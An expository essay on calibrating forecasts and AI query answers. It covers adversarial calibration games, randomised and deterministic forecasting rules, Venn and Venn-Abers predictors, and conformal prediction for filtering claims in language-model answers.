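Player 2 wins by imitating the simple opponent. On her turn, she adds a day with snow whenever the forecast is below 1/2 and a day without snow otherwise. She stops when the share of snow on the low-forecast days is at least 0.25 above the average forecast for those days, or the share on the other days is more than 0.25 below theirs. She always reaches this point in finite time. Player 1 may have left a group with an average error as large as 1/2 in the opposite direction, but each new day has an error of at least 1/2 in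 her direction, so three times as many new days are enough to produce the gap. If the record is m days long when her turn begins, she needs at most 3m + 1 more. Player 1 can then close the gap, but Player 2 can reopen it on every turn, so it never closes permanently. Since there are only countably many computable forecasters, and a union of countably many meagre sets is meagre, all of these forecasters fail on a typical sequence.

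This may reveal little about actual weather, or about the queries that a system will receive. The same game shows that a typical sequence has no long-run frequency of snow. Player 2 can add days without snow until fewer than 10% of all days so far are snowy, add snowy days on her next turn until more than 90% are, and keep alternating. When a fair coin is tossed repeatedly, the frequency of heads almost surely converges to one half, so by this standard coin tossing almost surely produces an untypical sequence. "Typical" here means something close to "reachable from any beginning", and a sequence can be typical in this sense without being likely.

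*On impossibility of sequential algorithmic forecasting* (V'yugin, 2006) gives an example that is harder to dismiss as a matter of definition. It describes a program that tosses coins and, with a probability as close to one as desired, writes an endless sequence on which every computable forecaster fails a computable check. The program is therefore very likely to produce one of the sequences to which every computable Bayesian gives probability zero. The small chance that the program gets stuck is essential, because otherwise one could compute the probabilities of its outputs and use them as a prior, and by Dawid's theorem a forecaster with that prior would be calibrated. Nobody has suggested that weather or warehouse queries arise in this way, but the program shows that an event can happen in practice even if every computable prior gives it probability zero.

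Belot's conclusion is more about rationality than forecasting. Statisticians already distrust a prior that fails to find the truth across a large set of possibilities, even if the prior gives that set probability zero. If we judge size topologically, every prior fails at calibration on such a set. Belot grants that this need not trouble working statisticians, because long-run calibration is remote from their practical questions. But anyone who holds that rational people must be coherent and update by conditioning has to accept that rationality requires people to be certain of success, even when they know that success is topologically rare among the possibilities they are considering.

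## A forecaster who randomises against an opponent

The opponent who makes it snow exactly when the forecast is below 1/2 has to know the forecast before he acts. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) keep it from him by having the forecaster randomise. Each evening she chooses probabilities, say 0.4 for announcing 25% and 0.6 for announcing 50%, and then draws the number she announces. They proved that she can be calibrated on every sequence of events, including one that an opponent makes up as he goes along. The result requires no prior and no assumptions about how the events arise. Oakes had already shown that a forecaster who doesn't randomise can't be calibrated on every sequence.

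The opponent may still know her method, every number she has announced and every past outcome. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, describe a version of the game in which he also sees tonight's probabilities, the 0.4 and the 0.6. Only the number she draws is hidden from him until he has fixed tomorrow's weather.

A query system usually meets this condition, because the facts are settled before it draws its answer. An opponent who knows the facts can pick a true or a false statement, but he has to pick it before he sees the answer. The protection fails if he can predict the draws, for instance by running a copy of the system with the same random seed, or if he can see the answer before deciding whether the query counts.

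### Reversing the order of moves

In *Calibrated Forecasts*, Hart (2022) gives a short proof that he found in 1995. Suppose the forecaster will answer T queries and may use only N evenly spaced numbers. With N = 10, these are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Both players then have a finite, though enormous, number of strategies.

Now let the opponent move first. He commits himself to a strategy, which may involve coin tosses of his own, and tells the forecaster what it is. After any history, she can work out the probability that the next statement is true, and she announces the nearest of her ten numbers. Two things can still go wrong:

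- Rounding moves each forecast by at most 1/(2N), which is 0.05 here.
- Chance makes the count of truths differ from its expected value. If she uses a number n times, the typical difference is at most ½√n. The total over all N numbers is largest when she uses them equally often, and it is then N × ½√(T/N) = ½√(NT). Per query, that is ½√(N/T), which is again 0.05 if T is 1,000.

Her expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore at most 0.1 after 1,000 queries. In general, N³ queries are enough to bring it down to 1/N.

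This was easy because she knew his strategy. The *minimax theorem*, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, shows that she doesn't need to know it. The theorem covers games in which two players each have finitely many strategies and may choose among them at random. If one player has a good enough reply to each strategy of the other, then she also has a single strategy that is good enough against all of them.

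Having a good reply to each of an opponent's strategies does not logically imply having one strategy that works against all of them, just as everyone has a mother but nobody is the mother of everyone. Randomising can make the inference valid. Suppose a man and a woman each put down a coin, and she wins if the coins match. If he tells her his probability of showing heads, she can win at least half the time by showing his likelier side. If she tosses her coin, she wins half the time without being told anything. If neither could randomise, she would always win when told his choice but could guarantee nothing otherwise.

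Hart recalls that several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review on the grounds that the result "cannot be true", and that the paper took seven years to appear. The result is true, but by Hart's bound it takes a million queries to bring the expected error down to at most 0.01. The proof also shows only that a suitable strategy exists, not how to find it.

### A procedure in numbers

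Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give an explicit rule short enough to follow by hand. The forecaster assigns each statement one of the numbers 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. For each number she records the *gap*, which is the share of statements given that number that were true, minus the number itself. A number she has never used has a gap of zero.

If some number has a gap of zero, she announces it. Otherwise she finds two neighbouring numbers with too many truths at the lower one and too few at the higher one. Such a pair always exists, because the gap at 0 can only be positive and the gap at 1 can only be negative. She announces one of the two at random, with probabilities that make the expected gap zero.

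Let N be 4, and let the opponent follow his usual plan of making a statement true if he expects a number below 1/2. In the first five rounds the forecaster tries 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. He can foresee each of these, so he makes the first two statements true and the other three false. The gaps are now 1, 0.75, −0.5, −0.75 and −1. From round 6 she chooses randomly between 0.25 and 0.5, so he has to guess which she will pick. The last two columns show one way the next rounds might go.

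| Round | Gap at 0.25 | Gap at 0.5 | Chance of 0.25 | Chance of 0.5 | Number drawn | In fact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.25 | false |
| 7 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 | false |
| 8 | 0.08 | −0.5 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.25 | true |
| 9 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.5 | true |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | false |

In round 6, for example, 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0. In round 10 the gap at 0.5 is zero, so the forecaster announces 0.5 without randomising. Her opponent can foresee this and make her wrong, but her calibration can tolerate one more error at 0.5 because the gap there was zero.

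To see why the rule works, let X be the sum, over all her numbers, of the squared gap times the number of uses. Suppose she announces c, which she has used n times before, with a share s of truths and hence a gap of e = s − c. Let a be 1 if the new statement is true and 0 if it is false. Some algebra shows that X changes by exactly

2e(a − c) − e² + (a − s)²/(n + 1).

If her two candidate numbers were equal, the first term would have an expected value of zero for either value of a, because the expected gap is zero. They differ by 1/N, so its expected value can be as large as the expected size of the gap divided by N. But |e|/N − e² is never more than 1/(4N²). The last term is at most 1/(n + 1), which becomes negligible as the number of uses grows. In the long run, X therefore grows by at most 1/(4N²) per query on average. The expected squared gap per query is then at most 1/(4N²) in the long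 run, and the expected ECE is at most 1/(2N), or 0.125 for N = 4. The opponent can influence only a, and the bound holds for either value.

Foster and Hart point out that a forecaster restricted to these numbers cannot do better, because every statement may have a probability of 1/(2N), halfway between two of them. With a finer grid, the limit is better but takes longer to reach.

Foster and Hart call the method "backcasting" because the forecaster predicts nothing and only makes sure that her past record tends to improve. She ignores what the query is about. This suits Lehner's inference module, whose designer cannot foresee the queries, which may concern a truck one time and a scanner the next. It also means that the number she announces is not evidence about the truck in particular.

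### What happens without feedback

The forecaster can correct her calibration errors only if she knows about them, so she has to learn after each answer whether the statement was true. Randomising doesn't help with the coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails if she never sees a toss. If her forecasts for heads average x, her ECE is 1 − x when the coin has two heads and x when it has two tails, so her expected ECE is 1/2 whatever she does.

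This is a severe restriction for a system like Lehner's, because users ask a module about things they can't easily check, and many of its answers will never be compared with the facts. Partial feedback is enough if the operator chooses at random which answers to check, after the system has given them. If one answer in ten is checked, the system can run the procedure on those alone. The unchecked answers will resemble them on average, but the system will need roughly ten times as many queries. If the operator checks only the answers that look wrong, the checked answers no longer represent the rest and the guarantee is lost.

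### Doing without the draw

Random answers are awkward because a user who asks the same question twice may get two different numbers, and because the system has to keep its draws unpredictable.

Gupta and Ramdas instead let the forecaster openly announce two neighbouring numbers, such as "0.45 or 0.55". The evaluator records the higher number as her forecast if the statement proves true, and the lower if it proves false. Their forecaster divides the scale into m equal intervals and uses the midpoints. If the share of true statements recorded at some midpoint lies within its interval, she announces that midpoint alone. Otherwise she announces two neighbouring midpoints, with too many true statements at the lower and too few at the higher, so that either outcome reduces an existing imbalance.

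Gupta and Ramdas allowed an error of half an interval and proved that, whatever the opponent does, the ECE exceeds this allowance by at most m/T, where m is the number of intervals and T is the number of queries. With ten intervals and 1,000 queries, the ECE is at most 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06. They also showed that if the forecaster must draw a single number, the excess can shrink no faster than 1/√T.

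The improvement depends partly on how the evaluator records her answers. Suppose the opponent makes a statement true if she announces a number below 1/2 or the pair "0.45 or 0.55", and false otherwise. After she has tried each of the ten midpoints once, her rule makes her alternate between "0.45 or 0.55", when the statement is always true, and plain "0.55", when it is always false. The evaluator records both answers under 0.55, finds that about half the statements are true, and is satisfied. A user who treats the two answers as practically the same will agree with him, but one who treats them as different reports would find that the first always accompanies a true statement and the second a false one.

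Foster and Hart's *continuous calibration* makes the same concession explicitly. It counts answers of 0.699 and 0.7 almost entirely together, because each answer contributes to several bins with weights that change gradually with the number. A forecaster can achieve continuous calibration without randomizing. For each number she might announce, she averages the past errors of the bins, weighting each bin by how much of the new answer would go into it. This average varies continuously with the number. If it is zero for some number, she announces that number. Otherwise it has the same sign everywhere, and she announces 1 if her past forecasts were too low and 0 if they were too high. In either case the next outcome can't add to the imbalance, apart from a small term that becomes negligible over many rounds. Because she makes no random draw, the guarantee holds even if the opponent hears the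 forecast before he acts.

Foster and Hart argue that a decision maker loses little by relying on this weaker form of calibration. Near the forecast at which she would switch actions, both actions are about equally good, so she can shift gradually from one to the other. But the opponent can exploit a rule that switches abruptly at 0.5 by arranging for all the true statements to get forecasts just below 0.5 and all the false ones just above.

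Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer apply a similar idea to betting in *Defensive Forecasting* (2005). An opponent bets against the forecaster at her own odds, as in Dawid's test with money, but he must first say how much he would stake at every possible forecast p. If his stake varies continuously with p, she can always choose a forecast that keeps his money from growing. Let S(p) be his stake on "true", with negative values for a stake on "false". If she announces p, he gains S(p)(a − p), where a is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". She announces a p at which S(p) is zero, so that he bets nothing. If there is no such p, he would bet on the same side at every p, because S is continuous. She then announces 1 if that side is "true" and 0 if it is "false", and at that price the bet can't win him anything.

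This forecaster can gain resolution from the people who bet against her. Suppose a bettor knows that the weather repeats itself with probability 0.8, and after a rainy day he offers a stake proportional to 0.8 − p, where p is her forecast of rain. He stakes nothing only if she forecasts 0.8, so she announces 0.8. She can also face many bettors by treating them as a single bettor who divides his money among their methods. If the total never grows, a method that started with a hundredth of the money can never multiply its share by more than 100. This approach excludes the opponent who changes sides abruptly at 1/2, because his stake is not a continuous function of her forecast.

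### How fast the error can shrink

Researchers usually state the error as a total over T rounds, which is T times the ECE. For each number the forecaster uses, they take the difference between the count of truths and the count she predicted, then add up the sizes of these differences. Hart's bound of 1/N after N³ queries corresponds to a total of T^(2/3), the rate that goes back to Foster and Vohra. An opponent can force a total of order √T just by tossing a fair coin, because the number of heads varies by about that much.

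Nobody narrowed this gap for two decades. In *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, Qiao and Valiant (2020) then constructed an opponent who forces a calibration error of at least T^0.528, up to a constant factor. In *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024) raised this to T^0.54389, with an opponent who ignores the forecasts. They also showed that the forecaster can do better than T^(2/3), but did not say by how much. In *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, Zhang (2026) found an algorithm that does this in a reasonable amount of computing time. In *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, Dai and Fishelson (October 2026) gave the first definite figure, T^0.662942288. Their proof relies on the minimax theorem and does not provide an efficient algorithm.

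As of late 2026, the right exponent is therefore known to lie between 0.544 and 0.663. For a million queries, ignoring constant factors, these exponents give totals of about 1,800 and 9,500, compared with 10,000 for the old bound.

Both sides of this work rest on a board game. One player points to an empty cell in a row. The other puts a plus or a minus there, and may remove minuses to its left and pluses to its right. The cells represent forecasts, and the signs represent remaining calibration errors. A plus at 0.7 means that more than 70% of the statements given 0.7 were true. The forecaster can reduce this surplus by answering 0.7 when the probability of truth is only 0.3. That helps her ECE, but it raises the expected squared error of that answer by 0.4² = 0.16 compared with answering 0.3. The fastest known ways to achieve a low ECE thus involve giving some answers that the forecaster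 would know to be wrong if she knew the opponent's probabilities.

The question is settled for measures that treat neighbouring forecasts alike. The *smooth calibration error* is the largest sum of the differences a − p that can be produced by multiplying each one by a weight between −1 and 1 that depends on p. The weights of two forecasts may differ by no more than the forecasts do. The *calibration distance* is the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. In 2025, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues described a deterministic forecaster that keeps this distance at or below 2√T + 1 on every sequence.

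*A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, November 2026) proves that √T is the best possible rate for both measures. Tossing a fair coin is not enough to show this, because a forecaster can cancel a surplus of heads by shading her next forecasts slightly upwards, which adds little to a smooth measure. Ji and Gu's opponent instead tracks the surplus of true statements over her forecasts, and the larger it grows, the more likely he makes the next statement to be true. To cancel the surplus, she then has to forecast even higher than this raised probability. Her forecasts end up too high when they are high and too low when they are low, and this pattern does increase a smooth measure. If she lets the surplus reach √T/3, he makes every remaining statement true, so it can never shrink. He does the reverse with a deficit. Some of the ideas for the proof came from the AI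 model GPT-6 Astra.

The choice of measure affects how many queries are needed. The deterministic forecaster needs about 40,000 queries to bring the average calibration distance down to 0.01, whereas Hart's bound requires a million for an ECE of 0.01.

### Calibration without knowledge

If a forecaster who knows nothing can be calibrated whatever happens, calibration can't show that she knows anything. Foster and Vohra (2011) discuss this in their survey *Calibration*, using the sequence of outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on.

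| Forecasts | ECE | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 every time | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, … | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The first two forecasters are both perfectly calibrated, although only the second has noticed the pattern. The third has noticed it too and is far more useful than the first, but she is not perfectly calibrated.

One reply is to demand calibration under more selection rules. A rule that picks every second round can expose the forecaster who always says 0.5. The survey reports a theorem by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra that for any countable collection of such rules, some randomizing forecaster is calibrated under every rule on every sequence. The collection can include all the rules that a computer could carry out, which is the standard that Dawid set. Rules that pick queries by subject lead to guarantees for separate groups of queries.

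This is a good answer in the long run. Forecasts that pass all computable checks are eventually as accurate as those of any computable rival, so a forecaster whose forecasts pass them must at some point notice that 0 and 1 alternate. But the theorem doesn't limit how long this takes. As Foster and Vohra describe the weakness, she will at some distant time look back and find her forecasts consistent with the past, but she has no assurance that they will agree with the future.

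Alvaro Sandroni proved, in another theorem covered by the survey, that a cleverer test cannot separate knowledge from ignorance either. Suppose a test reaches a verdict after a fixed number of rounds, and anyone who states the true probabilities has at least a 95% chance of passing. Then someone who knows the test but nothing about the events can also pass with a probability of at least 95%, whatever happens. The proof again reverses the order of moves. If the opponent had to reveal his strategy first, the forecaster could state its probabilities and pass with at least that probability. By a version of the minimax theorem, she can therefore do the same without knowing his strategy.

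A user who cares only whether a system's answers help, and not whether it "knows" anything, still needs a way of making it calibrated that doesn't discard useful information. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) show how to do this with someone else's forecasts, which may be informative but badly calibrated. A second forecaster who hears each forecast before giving her own can be calibrated and also beat the first forecaster's Brier score by the whole of its miscalibration term, apart from an arbitrarily small error.

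She does this by keeping a separate set of numbers for each forecast she hears. After hearing 0.1 she might use 0.101, 0.201 and so on, and after hearing 0.9 she might use 0.109, 0.209 and so on. She uses each number after only one of the first forecaster's forecasts, so her groups of answers are subdivisions of the first forecaster's groups. Subdividing a group can't lower the resolution. If she also keeps her own miscalibration close to zero, then by Murphy's decomposition her Brier score is no higher than the first forecaster's score minus the first forecaster's miscalibration, plus a small error. On the alternating sequence, the forecaster who says 0.1 and 0.9 has a Brier score of 0.01, all of it miscalibration, so the second forecaster's score approaches zero.

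The second forecaster can get the better score more simply. Whenever the first forecaster says 0.1, she announces the share of statements that were true on the earlier occasions when he said 0.1. Over n such occasions, her total squared error exceeds that of the best fixed replacement for his 0.1 by at most 1 + ln n, which is less than 0.01 per query for n = 1,000. But she may not be calibrated herself. If the first forecaster always gives the same number, her answers behave like those of Laplace's rule, and the opponent can again make statements true exactly when her number is below 1/2. Foster and Hart use the minimax theorem to secure both the better score and calibration against an opponent who can't foresee her number.

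This kind of correction is valuable when users would otherwise have to learn it themselves. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose purchasing team had learned to order more than its miscalibrated forecasting model suggested. When the company switched to a calibrated and much more accurate model, it lost money until the team unlearned the habit. A calibeating layer over the old model would have made the habit unnecessary. However, such a layer can't be relied on to supply resolution that the original forecasts lack. If the first forecaster answers 0.5 throughout the alternating sequence, his miscalibration is zero. Calibeating guarantees to beat his score only by the amount of his miscalibration, so in this case it guarantees no improvement.

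## A predictor calibrated on a sample of past queries

A forecaster who randomises can be calibrated whatever an opponent does, but she has to learn the truth after every answer and may need a million queries. An operator needs far fewer checked answers if she can assume that the past queries in her sample and the next query are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Once her staff have checked the answers to a few hundred past queries, she can calibrate a system on them without knowing what people will ask next, how the system works, or how probable any statement is.

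### Two numbers instead of one

Suppose that 20 of the checked statements were about the cold store, and that 14 of them were true. Someone now asks about the cold store again. The obvious answer is 14/20, or 0.7. Vovk, Shafer and Nouretdinov, in *Self-calibrating Probability Forecasting*, proposed giving two numbers instead. Their *Venn predictor* finds them in three steps:

1. It assumes that the new statement is false, adds it to the sample, and sorts all the statements into categories by a rule that ignores the order in which they arrived. If the categories are subjects, the cold store now has 21 statements, of which 14 are true. The share is 14/21, or 0.667.
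2. It assumes instead that the new statement is true and sorts again. The share is now 15/21, or 0.714.
3. It reports both shares.

*Venn-Abers Predictors* (Vovk and Petej, 2012) gives a precise sense in which one of the two numbers is perfectly calibrated. That number is the one based on the assumption that turns out to be correct, so it is 14/21 if the statement is false and 15/21 if it is true. Over all the occasions when this number is p, the statement is true with probability p.

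This holds because the number taken is always the actual share of truths in the category, with the new statement included. Suppose this share is 15/21. By exchangeability, the new statement is equally likely to be any of the 21, so it is true with probability 15/21. The predictor reports a pair that includes 15/21 whether or not the new statement is true. If the new statement is true, the other 20 include 14 truths, and the predictor reports 14/21 and 15/21. If it is false, the other 20 include 15 truths, and the predictor reports 15/21 and 16/21.

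This is weaker than it may sound, because the user doesn't know which number to use until she knows the answer. The true probability may also lie outside the range between the two numbers. If cold-store statements are true only 60% of the time, a sample of 20 will contain exactly 14 true ones about one time in eight, and both reported numbers will then be too high.

No predictor can do the same with a single number. Suppose that every cold-store statement is true with the same unknown probability, independently of the others. The next statement is then true with that probability whatever the predictor reports after seeing the sample, so a single report is calibrated only if it always equals the unknown probability, which no sample can ensure. The Venn predictor avoids this problem because it reports two numbers, and the truth of the new statement determines which one counts. Vovk and Petej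 also proved that any predictor that ignores the order of the sample and has this kind of calibration must include the two numbers of some Venn predictor among those it reports.

The gap between the two numbers indicates how much evidence they are based on. If the categories are subjects, the two numbers for a category with n past statements differ by 1/(n + 1). For a subject that nobody has asked about before, the predictor reports 0 and 1, which gives the user no information even though one of the two is certain to be right.

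The designer therefore has to choose categories that are neither too narrow nor too broad. Narrow categories give numbers that are far apart, while broad ones lower the resolution, so that a statement about a failed compressor gets the same answer as one about a closed door. Vovk and colleagues tried ten crude categories on 9,298 images of handwritten digits, assigning each image to a category by the label of the most similar other image. The predictor named the wrong digit in 4.25% of cases, while the error probabilities it reported averaged between 4.07% and 4.19%. It made 395 errors, about six more than the upper figure implies, which is well within chance. They also proved that some Venn predictors approach the true probability of each statement as the sample grows, so a predictor can be calibrated without losing resolution in the long run.

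Many systems already attach a score to each statement, and the *Venn-Abers predictor* uses these scores to form the categories. It assumes that a higher score should never mean a lower share of true statements, and it merges neighbouring statements wherever the sample violates this. Suppose the checked statements have scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, those at 0.3 and 0.8 are true, and the new statement has a score of 0.6. If the predictor counts the new statement as false, the outcomes in order of score are false, true, false, false, true. The middle three are out of order, so the predictor merges them into one category with a share of 1/3. If it counts the new statement as true, it merges only the statements at 0.3 and 0.4, and the new statement joins the one at 0.8 in a category with a share of 1. The predictor reports both 1/3 and 1, and the wide gap between them clearly indicates that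 four checked statements are too few. The two numbers converge as the sample grows, according to *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025).

Vovk and Petej tested the method on nine data sets with six learning algorithms. To compute squared errors, they had to merge the two numbers into one, and the merged forecasts were usually better than the algorithms' own. A common formula for merging them divides the higher number by one plus the gap between the two. For 14/21 and 15/21, this gives 15/22, or 0.682. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) uses this formula to predict when drivers will change lanes. The proof of calibration does not cover the merged number, and Vovk and Petej advise users to keep the pair.

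### Fixing the degree of belief first

A Venn predictor computes how strongly to believe a statement that the user chooses. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the 1990s, instead starts with a fixed degree of belief and finds a statement that warrants it. For example, if a user asks which dock truck 4 is at, the system might answer "dock 1 or dock 2", with a guarantee that its lists contain the right dock 90% of the time.

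The operator needs a score for how badly an answer fits what the system expected, such as 1 minus the probability the system gave that answer. She computes this score for the correct answer to each of 99 past questions and sorts the scores. For a 10% error rate, she uses the 90th smallest as a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.85. For a new question, the system lists every answer whose score is at most 0.85, which means every answer it considers at least 15% probable. If it gives the four docks probabilities of 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, it lists the first two.

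Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, prove the guarantee by ranking the 99 past scores together with the still unknown score of the correct answer to the new question. If there are no ties, exchangeability makes every rank from 1 to 100 equally probable for the new score. The correct answer is on the list exactly when the new score lies below the threshold. This happens when fewer than 90 past scores are smaller than the new score, so its rank must be 90 or lower. The probability that the list contains the correct answer, called its *coverage*, is therefore exactly 90/100. Ties can only raise it.

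With n past questions and an error rate α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. If no scores are tied, coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

This argument does not depend on the quality of the system. If the system's probabilities are close to random, the threshold will be high and most lists will include nearly every dock. The length of the lists therefore shows how informative the system is, much as resolution does for degrees of belief.

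The 90% applies to the list as a whole, so a manager who asks "is truck 4 at dock 1?" can't get an answer from it. Similarly, Grünwald's statistician could trust his own intervals but not his verdict on a threshold that somebody else had picked. Conformal prediction suits systems that may choose what to assert. A Venn predictor suits Lehner's module better, because the module has to take whatever statement the user puts to it.

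### Removing claims from a language model's answer

When someone asks a language model an open question, the model determines which claims the answer contains. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) presents an early design that keeps sampling answers from the model until the set has a chosen probability of containing an acceptable one. The user then has several answers and no guarantee about any one of them.

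*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a system that makes a single answer vaguer until it is probably right, then returns it. In the experiments, GPT-4 wrote an answer, split it into claims, and scored each one. The best-performing score of those tested was the number of times the claim reappeared in five new answers to the same question. The system then removes every claim that scores below a cut-off and joins the rest.

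To set the cut-off, people check every claim in a sample of past answers. For each answer, they find the safe cut-off, which is the lowest value such that it and all higher cut-offs remove every false claim. With 99 past answers and a 10% error rate, the system uses the 90th smallest safe cut-off. By the ranking argument, the new answer's safe cut-off is at or below that value with a probability of at least 90%, in which case every remaining claim is true.

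Mohri and Hashimoto checked 50 answers by hand for each of three kinds of question. For short biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from roughly a quarter to about 80% when the filter removed about half the claims. For example, the filter removed the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy's date of birth and three award nominations from his biography but kept his career at *The Globe and Mail*. For questions that people had typed into Google, the share rose from around 75% by about 15 percentage points when the filter removed a quarter of the claims. For mathematics problems, it rose by a similar amount when the filter removed a tenth.

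An answer with no claims left counts as correct, so the guarantee alone is little evidence that a filter is useful. If a filter empties 60% of answers and a quarter of the rest contain an error, 90% count as correct. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on models that had been given a reference text containing the answer. At high targets, the filters kept few of the true claims and often returned nothing. A bigger scoring model was not reliably better. A small model trained to judge whether one text supports another matched or outperformed large language models with less than a hundredth of the computation.

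Other designs offer different guarantees. *IntroConformal* (2026), which deals with answers about images, limits the average share of false claims among those it keeps. A system that leaves one false claim in every ten-claim answer would meet a 10% limit, although none of its answers would be entirely correct. An earlier method for models that may decline to answer limited the probability that a model answers and is wrong. A model that answers one question in five would meet a 10% limit even if half its answers were wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) instead aims to guarantee the share of correct answers among those the model gives.

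Filtering also does badly where claims depend on each other. If it removes the second step of a calculation, the third may still be true but no longer follow from the steps that remain. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) requires the remaining steps to support one another as well. This needs a map of which steps depend on which, and *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that a correct map may not be available in practice.

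In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) leave answers whole and choose among them. They drew 20 answers to each question from the model Llama 3.3 and had a stronger model score each claim, assuming the claims before it were true. The product of these scores is the answer's score, so an answer with ten claims at 0.95 each scores about 0.60. The system picks at random among the answers that score above a calibrated threshold, and "I don't know" is always one of the options.

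They compared this with their own version of Mohri and Hashimoto's filter on 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems. Both methods stayed within their error limits on the biographies. On the mathematics problems, the filter left many solutions incomplete once the correctness target reached 60%. The new method left fewer incomplete, and the solutions it gave were more often complete at higher targets. On the biographies, the result depends on how one values a refusal. The new method gave fuller answers when it answered, but the language model used as a judge rated a heavily cut biography above none, so the filter did better on average. The new method's biographies were also slightly more likely to contain an error.

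### What the average covers

The 90% is an average over samples as well as over queries. The operator has only one sample, and if its scores happen to be low, her threshold will be too low for every query that follows. With 99 independent past questions, coverage has a standard deviation of about three percentage points across samples. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 answers at random and calibrated on one half. The share of correct answers in the other half matched the target on average but had a standard deviation of about nine points.

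An average over queries can also hide errors concentrated in one group. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who gives each patient a range, with 95% coverage, for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Her ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they are right more than 95% of the time for everyone else.

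Coverage of 90% for each query separately would be better, but no useful method can guarantee it without further assumptions. Suppose that a system answers each yes-or-no query with a list that contains "true", "false" or both. The sample cannot rule out either answer to a query unlike any in it, so the list must contain "true" with a probability of at least 90%, and likewise "false". It must therefore contain both with a probability of at least 80%. For numerical answers, by the same reasoning, the range must include each possible number with a probability of at least 90%, so its expected length is infinite. The exception is a query that recurs, such as whether truck 4 has left, because the system can build up a record for that query alone.

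The limit also applies to degrees of belief. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) lists similar results for estimates of the mean of an unknown quantity, and a statement's probability is the mean of a quantity that equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Some methods avoid the limit by assuming that similar queries have similar chances of being true. They can approach the right coverage for each query as the sample grows, but the operator can't check the assumption for queries she hasn't seen.

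Barber and colleagues studied a weaker guarantee, such as 90% coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of all queries. A simple way to meet it is to miss only 1% of all answers, because even if every miss falls in one such group, the system misses at most 10% of that group. But with 99 past questions, a 1% error rate requires using the largest score in the sample as the threshold. If the guarantee extends to groups that make up a twentieth of queries, the threshold must be the 100th smallest score. The sample has only 99, so the system has to list every possible answer. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better than this if the guarantee covers all groups of a given size, but a guarantee is feasible for a limited collection of groups named in advance.

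Another option is to state a lower probability of correctness where the model is weak. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) shows that filtered answers can meet a guarantee on average while their reliability differs between popular and obscure topics. Its method lets the stated probability vary with the question and calibrates these stated levels, so the user gets a degree of belief suited to her question.

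### When people ask about something else

Exchangeability fails when users change what they ask, but a predictor can stay calibrated through some changes. If the staff switch from asking about the cold store to asking about the trucks, a Venn predictor that treats the two as separate categories stays calibrated, because new queries about trucks are still exchangeable with old ones about trucks. It loses calibration if the staff start to ask only about trucks that are already late, because those queries are not exchangeable with the earlier ones about trucks.

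Chen and colleagues tested the effect of such a mismatch on language models. They calibrated filters for a small model on the claims that Mohri and Hashimoto had collected from GPT-4, and the share of correct answers fell below the target, most clearly on mathematics. In another test they replaced 10, 25 or 50% of the true claims in new answers with plausible falsehoods, and the share dropped sharply. Adding falsehoods to the calibration sample at the same rate brought the share back to the target, but the filter then returned many more empty answers. The share still fell below the target if the operator underestimated the rate.

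If the operator knows how the mix of questions has changed, she can reweight the sample. Tibshirani and colleagues weight each past score by how much more common its kind of question is now than in the sample. They tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, with a target coverage of 90%. With no change in the mix, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of the true values. When they made certain kinds of measurement more common, coverage fell to 82.2%. With the correct weights, it rose to 90.8%.

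Reweighting reduces the effective size of the sample. Suppose that 80 of 100 past queries were about the cold store and 20 about trucks, and that the proportions are now reversed. Each cold store query gets a weight of 1/4 and each truck query a weight of 4. A common rule of thumb for the effective size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, here 10,000/325, or about 31 queries. If the sample had contained no truck queries, reweighting could not have corrected for their absence.

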